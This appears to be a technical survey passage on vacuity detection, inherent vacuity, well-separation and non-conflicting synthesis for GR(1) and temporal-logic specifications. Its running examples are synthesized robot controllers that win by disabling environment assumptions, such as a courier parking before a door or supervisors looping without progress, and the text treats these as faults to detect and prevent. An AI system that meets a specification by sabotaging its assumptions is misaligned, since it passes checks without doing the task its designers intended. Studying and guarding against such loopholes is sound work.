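Gurfinkel and Chechik suggested adding truth values to the logic instead of doing these runs one after another. The simplest version handles one subformula at a time and adds one value, M, for "matters". We replace the light with M and evaluate the formula. At a step where a parcel arrives and the buzzer sounds, M ∨ true is true, so the light makes no difference. If the buzzer stays silent instead, M ∨ false is M, so the result depends on the light. If the whole formula evaluates to M, the light matters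 somewhere in the model.

The logic needs many more values to track several subformulas, and the worst case remains exponential. Gurfinkel and Chechik conjectured that a model checker built for such logics would still be practical, because any one problem uses only some of the values.

Their method also covers formulas that fail. A formula can be false no matter what replaces one of its subformulas, perhaps because of a typing error. An engineer who knows this can correct the formula instead of studying the counterexample.

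### When the same subformula occurs twice

The polarity argument breaks down if a subformula occurs both positively and negatively. An example is

G(lamp → X lamp)

which means that once the lamp is lit, it stays lit. The left occurrence is negative and the right one is positive. If we replace both with true, we get G(true → X true), which holds on every trace. If we replace both with false, the result also holds on every trace. Testing the two constants therefore tells us nothing about the lamp. A replacement that is true at one step and false at the next would make the formula fail, but neither constant can do that.

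A tool can avoid the difficulty by testing the two occurrences separately, as Gurfinkel and Chechik did in 2004. Replacing only the left one with true gives GX lamp, which means the lamp is lit from the second step on. Replacing only the right one with false gives G ¬lamp, which means the lamp is never lit. These checks show whether either occurrence is redundant, but not whether the lamp as a whole affects whether the formula holds.

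We could instead return to the original definition and let any formula replace both occurrences, but the verdict then depends on things unrelated to the lamp. Suppose the lamp is always lit and the model has no other variables. Every step then has the same future, so any LTL formula about the lamp is either true at every step or false at every step. So G(ψ → X ψ) passes for every formula ψ, and the original pass counts as vacuous.

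If we add a clock signal, *tick*, that alternates between true and false and has no effect on the lamp, G(tick → X tick) fails, so the pass no longer counts as vacuous. We can also change the verdict without changing the model, by adding an operator for "at the previous step" to the logic. An engineer can then write a formula for "this is the first step", which is true once and false from then on.

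Armoni and colleagues found weaknesses of this kind in 2003 and proposed a definition based on traces instead of formulas. It replaces the subformula with a new proposition x, which can be true or false at any step of any trace, and asks whether the formula holds for every choice of x:

∀x G(x → X x)

This is false because x may be true at one step and false at the next. So under the trace definition, G(lamp → X lamp) never passes vacuously with respect to lamp, whether or not the model includes a clock.

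The definition still covers the obvious cases. If the rule about the lamp applies only when there is a request, the formula becomes G(request → (lamp → X lamp)). In a model without requests, this formula passes for every choice of x, so the pass is vacuous in `lamp`.

A tool can run this test with an ordinary model checker by adding x to the model as an unconstrained input and checking the formula with x in place of the lamp. The traces of the enlarged model combine every original trace with every possible history of x. For LTL, checking a pass this way is therefore in the same complexity class as model checking.

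### Formulas about branching futures

LTL describes individual traces. Beer and colleagues and Purandare and Somenzi worked with branching-time logics such as CTL, which also describe the different futures that a state can have. In CTL, A means "on every path from here" and E means "on some path from here". The formula

AG((AX p) ∨ (AX ¬p))

means that, at every state, p will have the same value at the next step whichever way the system goes.

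In their 2010 paper, Gurfinkel and Chechik argue that this formula should never pass vacuously in p, because every state has a successor and p has some value there. Under the trace definition, however, it does pass vacuously in a model with a single state that always leads back to itself. Each step has only one possible successor, so x has only one possible next value, and the formula passes for every choice of x.

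We can draw the same model with two identical states, each with transitions to itself and to the other. Then x can be true in one state and false in the other, and the formula fails. No CTL formula can distinguish the two drawings, yet the vacuity result depends on which one the engineer used.

Gurfinkel and Chechik's robust vacuity removes this dependence. Under their definition, a formula passes vacuously only if it passes for every choice of x in every model that behaves the same way as the original. Checking this takes a lot of computation, because for some models it requires deciding whether the formula is true in all models.

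| Check | What replaces the subformula | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity test, one occurrence | True or false, whichever is harder to satisfy | One extra model-checking run |
| Mutual vacuity, n atomic subformulas | True or false, for several subformulas together | Up to 3ⁿ runs |
| Trace definition, LTL | A new proposition that varies freely along each trace | Same complexity class as model checking |
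| Robust vacuity, CTL | A new proposition, in every model with the same behavior | Exponential time |
| Robust vacuity, CTL* (which combines CTL and LTL) | A new proposition, in every model with the same behavior | Doubly exponential time |

Ordinary CTL model checking takes only polynomial time, so checking a pass for robust vacuity can take far longer than obtaining the pass. Most engineers would rarely face that delay. If a subformula occurs only once, or always with the same polarity, the competing definitions agree and the test with true and false is enough. If "on every path" is the only path quantifier in a formula, a tool can check a pass with an ordinary model checker. Gurfinkel and Chechik expect checking for robust vacuity to be feasible in most practical applications.

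### Which vacuous passes interest engineers

Ben-David, who had worked on the 1997 IBM paper, later raised a more practical objection with Copty and other colleagues. *Vacuity in practice* (2015) notes that engineers do not regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity require algorithms that need a great deal of computation. The user of a model checker may therefore wait a long time for results of no interest.

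This seems to contradict the IBM team's statement that vacuous passes always point to a real problem, but the IBM method tested only one interesting subformula in each formula, and later methods test many more. Only these later methods find the cases of the arbiter that serves its clients in rotation and the philosophers' chopsticks. The question of whether a pass like the arbiter's is a fault also arises for policies that a robot has learned.

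Ben-David and colleagues propose a narrower notion, temporal antecedent failure, which extends Beatty and Bryant's idea to triggers that take several steps. Take the requirement that if an acknowledgment comes one step after a request, data follows one step later:

G(request → X(ack → X data))

Suppose requests occur in the model, but an acknowledgment never comes at the next step. A check that looks only for a request would find one and report no problem, even though the full trigger never occurs and the system never has to send data.

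To check such a requirement, a model checker can turn it into an automaton that tracks how much of the trigger has occurred. The automaton starts in a waiting state, moves to a second state after a request, and moves to a third if an acknowledgment follows. If the search never reaches the third state, the trigger never completes, and the missing event is the acknowledgment. Ben-David and colleagues derive their vacuity results from the automaton for the original property, so they don't need a separate run for each subformula. They also explain to the user why a pass is vacuous. In their experiments, finding the vacuous passes and the reasons for them added a negligible amount to the total running time.

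In their experience, temporal antecedent failure always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. Like the IBM figure, this claim summarizes what practitioners have seen. It is still plausible, because an engineer who writes a trigger presumably expects it to occur sometimes.

The narrower check would have missed the overflow in Purandare and Somenzi's multiplier, because the triggers of the multiplier's requirements occurred in the first cycle. It is also better suited to conditional guarantees whose triggers a finite sequence of events can complete, such as "request, then acknowledgment". No finite sequence can complete the courier's assumption that the door opens infinitely often, so an engineer still needs the older test, which replaces the guarantee with false, to catch the parked courier.

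Another way to handle uninteresting results is to report them all but put the important ones first. *Timed vacuity* ranks vacuity results by significance and extends vacuity detection to requirements with deadlines in continuous time. A pass on such a requirement can be suspicious because the requirement would also hold with a tighter deadline, for example if the courier has ten minutes for each delivery but would meet any limit above two. According to the same paper, most industrial model-checking tools already include some form of vacuity detection.

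## The case for checking the specification first: inherent vacuity and well-separation

Vacuity detection needs a finished agent or a model of one. In synthesis, there is no agent until the tool has run, and by then the specification has determined which agents the tool may return. Some researchers therefore look for vacuous guarantees in the specification itself. Their tools make much the same substitutions as a vacuity check, but test them against every agent that satisfies the specification, or any agent that could satisfy it.

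### Parts that matter in no system

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* calls a formula inherently vacuous if some part of it plays no role in any system that satisfies it. An example is

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant)

The first half requires an eventual grant whenever the resource is busy, and the second half requires one whenever it is not. One of the two applies at every step, so the formula is equivalent to GF grant, and the value of *busy* makes no difference.

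To detect this, a tool replaces *busy* with a new proposition x that can vary freely, as in the trace definition of vacuity. With no system to check, it considers all possible traces and looks for one that satisfies the original formula φ but not the version with x:

φ ∧ ¬φ[busy ← x]

If no trace satisfies this combined formula, φ is inherently vacuous. No trace satisfies it in the example, because any trace that satisfies φ contains infinitely many grants, so the version with x also holds for every choice of x. The tool can skip the opposite comparison, because a formula that holds for every choice of x also holds when x copies *busy*.

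The test therefore reduces to satisfiability, which is whether a formula is true on any trace. Both problems take polynomial space for LTL. For synthesis, a designer would rather compare two formulas by the agents that satisfy them than by the traces. "The environment never sends a request" is true on some traces and a contradiction is true on none, but no agent can guarantee either, so the two are equivalent when compared by agents. This comparison takes doubly exponential time, as does checking realizability.

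The paper proves that if every system that satisfies a formula does so vacuously, then some single part of the formula is idle in all of them. The test therefore cannot miss a formula because different parts are idle in different systems. To see why, suppose that each part matters in at least one system that satisfies the formula. We can combine these systems into one that first chooses which of them to imitate. The combined system satisfies the formula non-vacuously, because every part matters in it.

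Such formulas arise when several engineers each describe one mode of a system without noticing that the modes together cover every case. A beginner who wants to say "once an error is raised, it stays raised" might also mistakenly write G(error → (error U error)), where U means "until", which is true on every trace.

The paper cites an earlier experiment on a real design block with a specification of 50 formulas, where 9 formulas in one set of 17 were redundant. A redundant formula does no harm in itself, and a designer may want to keep separate rules for two modes that a later version will treat differently. For synthesis, though, the paper recommends the shorter formula because it produces a smaller system in less time.

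### Requirements that disable each other

A more serious case is a requirement that prevents another from ever applying. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, give this example:

- If someone presses the button for more than 5 seconds, the assist function must not then stay off for more than 10 seconds.
- Nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds.

The two requirements are consistent, so they pass a standard consistency check. But in any system that satisfies both, the first requirement never forces the assist function to turn on. The designer may have meant the 3-second limit to apply only before startup. If so, adding that condition makes the first requirement non-vacuous.

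Post and colleagues' tool turns each requirement into an automaton with clocks that tracks how much of the forbidden sequence has occurred. For the first requirement, the sequence is a long press followed by a long period with the function off. The tool then runs all the automata together and searches for a state in which only the last stage of the sequence is missing. The second requirement ends every press after 3 seconds, so the sequence never gets past its first stage, and the tool reports the first requirement as vacuous.

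They tried the tool on ten software components from car projects at Bosch, with more than 200 requirements that engineers had already reviewed thoroughly by hand. The tool found no vacuity in eight components and ran out of memory on another. In the tenth, which had 81 requirements, it found one that could never apply. This requirement said that regeneration must start within a millisecond if the accelerator pedal is at 0 and the brake is on. Another requirement put the pedal's value "between 0 and 100", and the formal version excluded the endpoints, so the pedal could never be at 0. More than 60 other requirements separated the two requirements in the document, which may be why the reviewers missed the conflict. After the tool reported it, finding and fixing the mistake took about half an hour.

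The check ran out of memory on a component with only 10 requirements, while the component with 81 was among the smallest to check. Additional requirements can rule out combinations of states and so shrink the search. Post and colleagues expect the method to work for single components but probably not for a whole car.

Maoz and Shalom (2020), in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, adapted the idea to GR(1), again by reducing it to satisfiability. Their tool checks for vacuous elements, such as an assumption or guarantee that adds nothing, and for vacuous values in a variable's domain. It also computes a vacuity core, which shows the designer the cause of the vacuity. For the Bosch pedal, a core could consist of the value range alone, so an engineer would not have to search the other 79 requirements. Maoz and Shalom found that vacuities were common in benchmark specifications from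 the literature and that removing the vacuous elements sometimes made synthesis much faster.

### Testing whether an agent can break the assumptions

None of these checks would detect the problem of the courier parking in front of the door. GF open → GF deliver is not inherently vacuous, because a robot that waits beside the door satisfies it by delivering parcels. The designer needs to know whether a different robot could satisfy the formula without delivering any parcels.

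Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, developed a test for this. It reuses the ordinary synthesis algorithm on an altered specification:

1. Keep all the assumptions.
2. Replace the agent's initial and safety guarantees with true, so that it may choose any output.
3. Replace its liveness guarantee with false, which it can never meet.
4. Solve the game and see whether the agent can still win.

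To test whether a specification is well-separated, a tool replaces the agent's guarantees with false. The agent can then win only by making an assumption fail. If it has a winning strategy from some state that the environment can reach while obeying its own rules, the specification is not well-separated. A vacuity check also replaces a guarantee with false, but here the tool checks whether any agent could pass.

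In the formula for the GR(1) game, setting Bⱼ to false removes the first term, and the outermost loop goes with it:

μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. [ Cpre(Y) ∨ (¬Aᵢ ∧ Cpre(X)) ]

For the courier, Y starts empty and the environment always has a permitted input, so the first pass depends on the second term. The algorithm looks for the largest set of shut-door states within which the robot can keep the play. It discards states where the robot is away from the door, because the environment can open it, and keeps those where the robot is in front, because the door has to stay shut and the robot can remain there. The second pass adds nothing, so the winning states are exactly those where the robot is blocking the shut door. The specification is not well-separated, because the test drops the requirement that the robot start elsewhere, which lets the robot start in one of these states and win at once.

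Maoz and Ringert classify such failures by when the agent can force the violation (from the start or only from some later state) and by which type of assumption fails (initial, safety or liveness). The courier robot can force a violation of a liveness assumption from the start. Their tool also finds a core, a minimal set of assumptions that causes the problem. In the courier example, the core contains two assumptions: that the door opens infinitely often and that it cannot open while the robot is in front of it. If we drop either one, the robot can no longer force a violation.

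Adding the guarantee "never stand in front of a shut door", as a defender of the plain implication would, does not help the specification pass, because step 2 throws the guarantee away. The designer has to change the assumption instead, for example to

GF(open ∨ front)

where *front* means that the robot is in front of the door. Now a parked robot makes the assumption true by its own presence and violates the specification by not delivering. A robot that waits to one side still succeeds, because the assumption then requires the door to keep opening.

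Maoz and Ringert ran their tools on 79 specifications and concluded that the fault is common. But the test can be slow. Conner and colleagues synthesized a controller from one handwritten robot specification in about 65 minutes, but the well-separation test on the same specification had not finished after 12 hours. *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) provides heuristics that detect the fault faster and a way to synthesize controllers that do not exploit it.

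### How students met the fault

Ma’ayan and Maoz, in *Using Reactive Synthesis* (2023), followed 20 undergraduates who worked in pairs with the Spectra synthesis tool during a 13-week class. The students wrote controllers for a patrolling robot, a robot vacuum cleaner and a road junction, among other tasks. Ma’ayan and Maoz collected 599 versions of 88 specifications and more than 2,800 chat messages. They explained what specifications mean but not how synthesis works, because they wanted to see how ordinary software engineers would cope.

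The students struggled most with unrealizable specifications, which made up 12% of those they committed. Six of the ten teams also discussed specifications that were not well-separated. The students noticed unrealizable specifications immediately because these produce no controller, but a specification that is not well-separated still produces one, and in many cases they discovered the fault only after watching the controller run for some time. One team suspected its assumptions only after a realizable specification produced a controller that met none of the guarantees.

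Another team mistakenly assumed that an engine fault would clear in the same time step that the robot reached its starting point. The environment moves first in each step, so it would have had to clear the fault before knowing where the robot would go. The robot could therefore break the assumption by returning to its starting point. The team changed the assumption so that the fault clears one step after the robot arrives, which made the specification well-separated.

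The tool can show how a controller forces a violation, but one explanation had more than 150 states, and the team that received it found it "quite impossible to follow". Some students also confused assumptions with guarantees. One team wrote several rules for a "freeze mode" as assumptions instead of guarantees, so the tool treated requirements on the robot as assumptions about the environment. The specification was still realizable and well-separated, so neither check revealed the mistake.

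All the participants reported finding bugs in specifications that had passed both checks, so a specification can pass both without expressing what its author wanted. Most looked for bugs by running the controller against a random simulation, which can miss rare events. One team described problems that appeared only once in many runs. The participants were students at one university using one tool, so the study doesn't show how often experienced engineers make the same mistakes.

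### Robot supervisors that stopped trying

Conner and colleagues (2026) traced the fault from specification to controller. Their software generates a GR(1) specification from a description of a robot's capabilities, such as moving, grabbing or placing, and synthesizes a supervisor that activates them one at a time. At the step after each activation, the environment signals whether the capability completed or failed.

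If every attempt could fail, no supervisor could guarantee its task. One remedy, which they call Fair-Outcome, is to assume that attempts eventually succeed. For moving, the first version of this assumption was

GF(move → X done)

In their model of a delivery robot, the supervisor has to log each failed move before it tries again. The robot is not trying to move at the logging step, so the implication's condition is false and the assumption counts as met. The assumption is therefore too weak to make the specification realizable, because the environment can make every move fail without violating it.

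The natural repair is a flag, *pending*, that turns on when the supervisor orders a move and stays on until a move is completed:

GF(pending → X done)

This makes the specification realizable, but the supervisor controls whether there is another attempt. If a move fails and the supervisor never orders another, the flag stays on forever, and the environment cannot report a completed move because no move is under way. The supervisor then wins because the environment can no longer satisfy its assumption.

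The synthesis tool found strategies that do this. The robot was supposed to bring butter and bread from the kitchen to the dining table. In one strategy, it could enter a three-state loop in which it never moved and kept trying to put an item down, whether or not the attempt succeeded. Conner and colleagues synthesized this version 44 times, varying the encoding and the order of the variables, and all 44 strategies contained a trap of this kind. The size of the tool's data structures did not indicate the problem.

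They first noticed it by inspecting a strategy by hand, and then wrote an auditor to find such traps automatically. The auditor treats the synthesized strategy as a graph and groups states that can all reach one another. It reports a trap if the strategy can enter a group that contains a cycle but has no path to a cycle containing the goal. The running time is proportional to the size of the graph, and the pipeline does not build a controller from a strategy that fails this check.

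Their other remedy, System-Goal, drops the assumption about success and weakens the guarantee, much as in the specification for the Lego forklift. The guarantee now requires that, infinitely often, either the robot is at its goal or an attempt has just failed. The supervisor then has no assumption about success that it could make false. Conner and colleagues compared the two remedies in six models from four domains. The table shows Fair-Outcome with the flag and System-Goal without it.

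| Model | Fair-Outcome: well-separated? | Fair-Outcome: audit | System-Goal: well-separated? | System-Goal: audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker, no failures modelled | yes | passed | yes | passed |
| Coffee maker with failures | no | passed | yes | passed |
| River-crossing puzzle | no | passed | yes | passed |
| Delivery robot | no | trap | no | passed |
| Delivery robot that must open containers | no | trap | no | passed |
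| Quadcopter | no | trap | yes | passed |

Every trap came from a specification that had failed the well-separation test. Rejecting all such specifications would have avoided the traps, but would also have ruled out four of the models' usable supervisors. Conner and colleagues leave open whether a well-separated specification can produce such traps.

They also tried to repair the delivery robot's specification by adding a guarantee that the supervisor keeps retrying. The strategy did not change, because the new rule was a liveness guarantee, and once the supervisor has made a liveness assumption fail, it no longer has to meet any liveness guarantee. They suggest using a safety rule about retries instead, which would have to state when the robot may give up.

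### Why a check of the specification cannot clear a controller

The delivery robot failed the test even under System-Goal, for a reason unrelated to retries. One assumption was that the robot never carries two items at once. The supervisor's rules forbid picking up a second item, but the well-separation test discards those rules, so the robot can pick up two. The assumption described the current step, so the environment did not break it until the robot held both items, and by then no permitted input remained.

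Conner and colleagues rewrote the assumption to restrict the next step instead, and compared the two versions in seven configurations. This finding disappeared in all seven, and five of the specifications became well-separated. The two Fair-Outcome configurations still failed the test because of the *pending* flag. The synthesized strategy was identical before and after the rewrite in every pair, so the Fair-Outcome strategies still had the same traps.

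A pass can mislead as well. Suppose the courier can choose which parcels to accept, and its designer writes

G(accept → F deliver)

with the repaired assumption about the door. A robot that never accepts a parcel satisfies this. The formula is not inherently vacuous, because other robots accept parcels and deliver them. The specification is also well-separated, because refusing parcels does not stop the door from opening. To discover that this particular robot is useless, an engineer has to check the robot, for instance with the vacuity test that replaces *deliver* with false.

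The auditor examines the particular controller, but it checks only whether a path to the goal remains. A supervisor passes even if it can loop forever without taking that path. Under System-Goal, repeated failed attempts also satisfy the guarantee, so a supervisor can pass every check and still never finish its task. Conner and colleagues flew a quadcopter more than a dozen times with System-Goal supervisors that had passed the audit. When the tracking system dropped out during some flights, the supervisor logged the failure and landed. The quadcopter audit counted a programmed abort as reaching the goal, so even a perfect result would not have shown that the mission could succeed.

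*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* includes a stricter setting that would flag the courier's rule about accepted parcels. In this setting, the tool reports a part of the formula if some agent could satisfy the specification with that part idle, even if other agents could not. But it would also flag

G(request → F(grant₁ ∨ grant₂))

because an agent could always use the first grant and never the second. The designer may have intended to leave that choice open, or may have wanted both grants and written the wrong operator. The tool cannot tell which.

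## The case for forbidding an agent to disable its own assumptions

A check can detect that an agent wins by disabling its assumptions, but someone then has to rewrite the specification and run the synthesis tool again. Other researchers change the synthesis problem so that such an agent does not count as a solution.

Majumdar and colleagues use their six-cell maze to argue for this restriction. The tool slugs produced a robot that parks in a moving obstacle's way forever and wins without doing its job. The same maze allows a better strategy. The robot starts in the lower right corner and the obstacle in the lower left. The robot waits until the obstacle has moved into the upper row, then drives to the lower middle cell and waits there until the obstacle reaches the upper right corner. This frees the route to the upper left corner, which the robot can then visit. Both then return in the same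 way.

Adding a simple rule against parking does not rescue the plain implication here. If the designer bans the lower left corner, the robot can park in the middle passage instead, and the designer can't ban the passage because the robot's route runs through it. Requiring the robot to keep leaving the passage doesn't help either, because that is a liveness guarantee, which the robot no longer has to meet once it has blocked the obstacle for good. Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem (2015) argue more generally in *Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* that adding an exception for every such case would defeat the purpose of synthesis, because the cases can be numerous and hard to find.

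### Keeping the assumptions possible

Majumdar and colleagues call a strategy non-conflicting if the environment can always still meet its liveness assumptions. To state this exactly, let L(f) be the set of infinite traces that can occur when the agent follows strategy f, and let L(A) be the set of traces on which all the liveness assumptions hold. The function pfx collects the finite beginnings of a set of traces. The condition is

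pfx(L(f)) = pfx(L(f) ∩ L(A))

The left side contains every finite history that can occur under f. The right side contains only the histories that can continue, with the agent still following f, into a trace on which the assumptions hold. If the two sides are equal, the environment can still satisfy the assumptions after any history that can occur under f.

The robot that slugs produced fails as soon as it settles in the lower left corner, because it will never leave and the obstacle can never visit that corner again. The patient robot passes because it always keeps a route to the next corner open for the obstacle.

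The agent must also satisfy the plain implication that if the assumptions hold, so do the guarantees. Unlike the implication alone, the two requirements together ensure that the assumptions and guarantees both hold, as long as the environment meets its assumptions whenever the agent has not prevented it from doing so.

### Why no rule about single traces is enough

A designer cannot get the same effect by adding another LTL formula to the specification, because an LTL formula is true or false of a single trace, while non-conflictingness depends on which other traces were possible.

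Suppose a courier robot can see a lamp that people switch on and off as they like. One version of the robot parks in front of the door forever and ignores the lamp. A second version also parks there, but moves aside for good if the lamp ever comes on. The two behave identically as long as the lamp stays off, yet only the second is non-conflicting, because someone could switch on the lamp at any time and then open the door.

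For any other pattern of lamp signals, we can build a similar robot that stays parked while the lamp follows the pattern and moves aside at the first deviation. Every trace of the permanently parked robot is therefore also a trace of some non-conflicting robot. A formula that rejects the parked robot must reject one of its traces, so it also rejects a robot we wanted to keep.

Majumdar and colleagues make the same point with a small graph. From each of its states, some path leads to a state where the assumption holds. This is no longer true if we delete every trace except one that loops forever without reaching such a state. Deleting traces can never make a system violate an LTL formula it satisfied before, so no LTL formula can express the condition. In the branching-time logic CTL, the condition for the courier is AG EF *open*, which means that from every state the robot can reach, some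 path leads to an open door.

### A fourth fixed point

The standard GR(1) algorithm accepts a state if some assumption is unmet and the agent can keep the play in such states. It doesn't ask whether the assumption could still come true. Majumdar and colleagues add that question as a fourth, innermost loop:

Zⱼ = μY. ⋁ᵢ νX. μW. [ (Bⱼ ∧ Cpre(Zⱼ₊₁)) ∨ Cpre(Y) ∨ (¬Aᵢ ∧ Pre(W) ∧ Cpre(W ∨ (X ∧ ¬Aᵢ))) ]

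Pre(W) contains every state from which some permitted input and some permitted output lead into W. Unlike Cpre, it includes states from which the agent needs the environment's cooperation to reach W. W starts empty, and its first members must come from one of the first two terms, which represent progress towards a guarantee. A waiting state is added only if some move leads from it to a state already in W. Every waiting state is therefore a finite number of steps from progress, provided the environment cooperates.

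In the courier's game, the states where the robot is delivering enter W first. Next come the states where the door is shut and the robot is elsewhere, because someone may open the door and the robot can then deliver at once. The states where the robot stands in front of the shut door enter last, because it has to move away before anything else can happen. The tool builds a strategy that always moves to the available state that entered W earliest, so a robot in front of the door has to drive away and a robot beside the door stays there. The standard algorithm added all the shut-door states in the same pass, so their order gave no basis for choosing waiting over parking in front of the door.

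If we break the robot's arm, no state enters W. The tool reports that the specification is unrealizable, whereas the standard algorithm still counts a robot in front of the shut door as winning.

Under the new loop, the courier could still meet its guarantee forever while blocking the door if it could also deliver through a hatch. To prevent this, Majumdar and colleagues test whether the agent could meet all its guarantees on a trace where a given assumption fails. If so, they add that assumption to the guarantees. This doesn't change which traces satisfy the implication, because the agent has to meet its guarantees only when the assumptions hold.

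Adding a fourth fixed-point loop doesn't raise the worst-case bound. Computing d alternating fixed points over N states takes on the order of N^⌈d/2⌉ steps, which is N² for both three and four loops. With n guarantees and m assumptions, the number of symbolic steps stays on the order of n·m·N².

### What the experiments measured

Majumdar and colleagues implemented the algorithm in slugs and compared it with the standard one on larger mazes. They then repeated the comparison with an obstacle that could move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, so the robot could not block it.

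| Maze (columns × rows) | Can the robot block the obstacle? | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | yes | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | yes | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | yes | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |
| 3 × 10 | no | 1,119 states, 1 s | 1,513 states, 13 s |
| 3 × 20 | no | 3,926 states, 37 s | 6,000 states, 163 s |
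| 63 × 2 | no | 4,938 states, 2 s | 15,465 states, 54 s |

Whenever blocking was possible, the standard algorithm returned a strategy that blocked. In the maze with 20 rows, that strategy had 64 states. When blocking was impossible, the same algorithm's strategy had 3,926 states, so most of the difference in size between the two algorithms' strategies came from having to do the task. The new algorithm was still several times slower when blocking was impossible for both, so the difference in time is due to the method itself.

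Ehlers and colleagues had published an independent solution four years earlier. Their definition also protects safety assumptions. They first delete every move that would leave the environment without a permitted input, then require a path from every winning state to each of the environment's goals. The finished controller cycles through the environment's goals along with its own, and skips an environment goal if the environment doesn't take an opportunity to reach it.

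In the largest test, a robot and an obstacle shared a maze of 32 by 32 cells with one door, which gave about two million game positions. Standard synthesis took 28 seconds and cooperative synthesis took 464 seconds, about 17 times as long. On a grid of 15 by 8 cells, the times were 0.8 and 1.3 seconds. On this smaller grid, the standard controller often drove the robot towards the obstacle to trap the obstacle in a corner, even when the robot's goal was free.

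These experiments all used grid worlds, while Gorenstein and colleagues evaluated a similar method on benchmark specifications from the literature. Their "kind" controllers never prevent the environment from satisfying an assumption, even when the specification allows it. Gorenstein and colleagues report that the method is effective, and they published their benchmarks, raw data and scripts.

### When an agent may give up on an assumption

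The earlier *Synthesis of Live Behaviour Models* (D'Ippolito, Braberman and colleagues, 2010) defines two standards for a controller. A best-effort controller may make the assumptions impossible to meet only if every other correct controller would have had to do so after the same history. An assumption-preserving controller may never do so while the environment could still have met them.

Suppose a one-way lift takes the courier robot to the basement, where it can no longer deliver anything but can hold the office door shut by remote control. A controller that always sends the robot down to hold the door shut fails even the best-effort standard, because another correct controller would keep the robot upstairs and leave the door free. But a controller that lets the robot either wait beside the door or ride down and hold it shut meets that standard. Until the robot rides down, the door can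 still keep opening. Once it is in the basement, every correct controller would have to hold the door shut, because the robot would violate its specification if the door kept opening. This controller still isn't assumption-preserving, because the door could have kept opening if the robot had let go. The best-effort standard therefore allows an agent to put itself where it can meet its specification only by violating the assumption, as long as its controller also allowed it to stay upstairs.

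Non-conflictingness is stricter than either. An assumption-preserving agent still meets its requirement if the environment itself makes the assumptions impossible to satisfy, for example if a caretaker bricks up the door. A non-conflicting strategy must avoid every history in which this happens, so no such strategy exists if the environment can do it whatever the agent does.

D'Ippolito and colleagues' algorithm doesn't enforce either standard, but they prove that every solution meets both if the environment can fulfil its assumptions from every state, whatever the controller does. This condition is close to the later well-separation test. Their own example fails it, in which a robot arm moves two types of product between an oven, a drill and a press, on the assumption that raw products of both types keep arriving. To keep the model finite, D'Ippolito and colleagues let each finished product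 return as a raw one. If the arm does nothing, no product is ever finished, so raw products stop arriving, the assumption fails, and the arm satisfies its specification. They suggest assuming instead that each product the arm puts on the out tray eventually comes back, an assumption that an idle arm can't break.

### Obliging games and levels of cooperation

Obliging games, which date from 2010, are a general framework for such requirements. The agent must ensure a strong condition against every environment and always leave the environment able to cooperate in fulfilling a weak condition as well. *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) calls such strategies gracious. If the strong condition is the implication and the weak condition is the assumption, a gracious strategy is the same as a non-conflicting one. If the strong condition is the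 guarantee alone, the game is harder to win, because the courier has to deliver even when nobody opens the door.

*Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024) turns the requirement that the agent keep a weak condition possible into moves in an ordinary game. The agent must name a witness, a complete continuation on which the weak condition holds. If the condition doesn't hold on the witness, the opponent can show this by following it forever. The parked courier would lose this game because it can't name any continuation on which the door opens again.

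The 2020 paper handles general conditions by reducing an obliging game to an ordinary one, but the number of states grows exponentially with the size of one condition and faster than exponentially with the size of the other. GR(1) avoids this growth by restricting the form of both conditions.

In *Cooperative Reactive Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and Könighofer (2015) consider which of the assumption, the guarantee and the implication the agent can enforce, and which it can only keep possible, instead of fixing one requirement in advance. The 128 combinations reduce to 15 distinct levels, including one that requires nothing. Their tool searches for the highest level that some agent can achieve.

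The paper illustrates the levels with an IT provider. Whenever a customer's computer breaks, the provider must eventually deliver a new one, or repair the old one and bring free printing supplies. The contract assumes that blocked roads eventually clear and that a technician who can reach the customer eventually succeeds. It doesn't mention that the provider itself can block the road.

| What the provider does | Is the guarantee met? | Can the assumptions still hold? |
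|---|---|---|
| Blocks the road and sends nothing | no | no |
| Blocks the road and sends printing supplies | only if the computer recovers by itself | no |
| Leaves the road open and sends a technician with supplies | if the assumptions hold | yes |
| Blocks the road and delivers new computers | always | no |
| Leaves the road open and delivers new computers | always | yes |

All five providers satisfy the plain implication. A ban on disabling assumptions would allow only the third and the fifth. It would reject the provider that blocks the road and delivers new computers, even though that provider's customer gets everything promised in the contract. Bloem and colleagues rank that provider neither above nor below the one that sends a technician, because the guarantee matters more in some applications and the rest of the traffic matters more in others.

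Their agents can also move up a level while running. Suppose a robot must once ask a person to perform a fixed sequence of actions in order to succeed, and the person might get the sequence wrong. The robot can't guarantee at the start that the assumption will remain possible to satisfy. If the person gets the sequence right, the robot can protect the assumption from then on by never asking again. Synthesizing such agents takes doubly exponential time, as ordinary LTL synthesis does. Ehlers and colleagues considered this too slow for robotics, so they developed a method for GR(1) alone.

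### Giving the environment its own objective

The remaining approaches treat the environment as a second agent with its own specification. In assume-guarantee synthesis, as Bloem and colleagues (2014) describe it, a tool computes both agents at once. Together they must satisfy both specifications. If either agent is replaced by another that satisfies the same specification, the remaining agent must still satisfy its own.

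Suppose a sender must signal infinitely often but never at two consecutive steps, and a repeater must signal exactly one step after the sender does. A repeater that copies what it reads works with every correct sender. Now suppose the repeater must also never stay silent for two steps in a row. A sender that signals at every second step would let the repeater meet this requirement, but another correct sender may signal less often, so assume-guarantee synthesis finds no solution.

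The requirement that both specifications hold together rules out a courier that always blocks the door, but it protects only the caretaker that the tool computed. A courier could cooperate with that caretaker and still park in front of the door as soon as a different one behaves unexpectedly. The second caretaker would then fail its specification, and the courier would have no further obligations to it.

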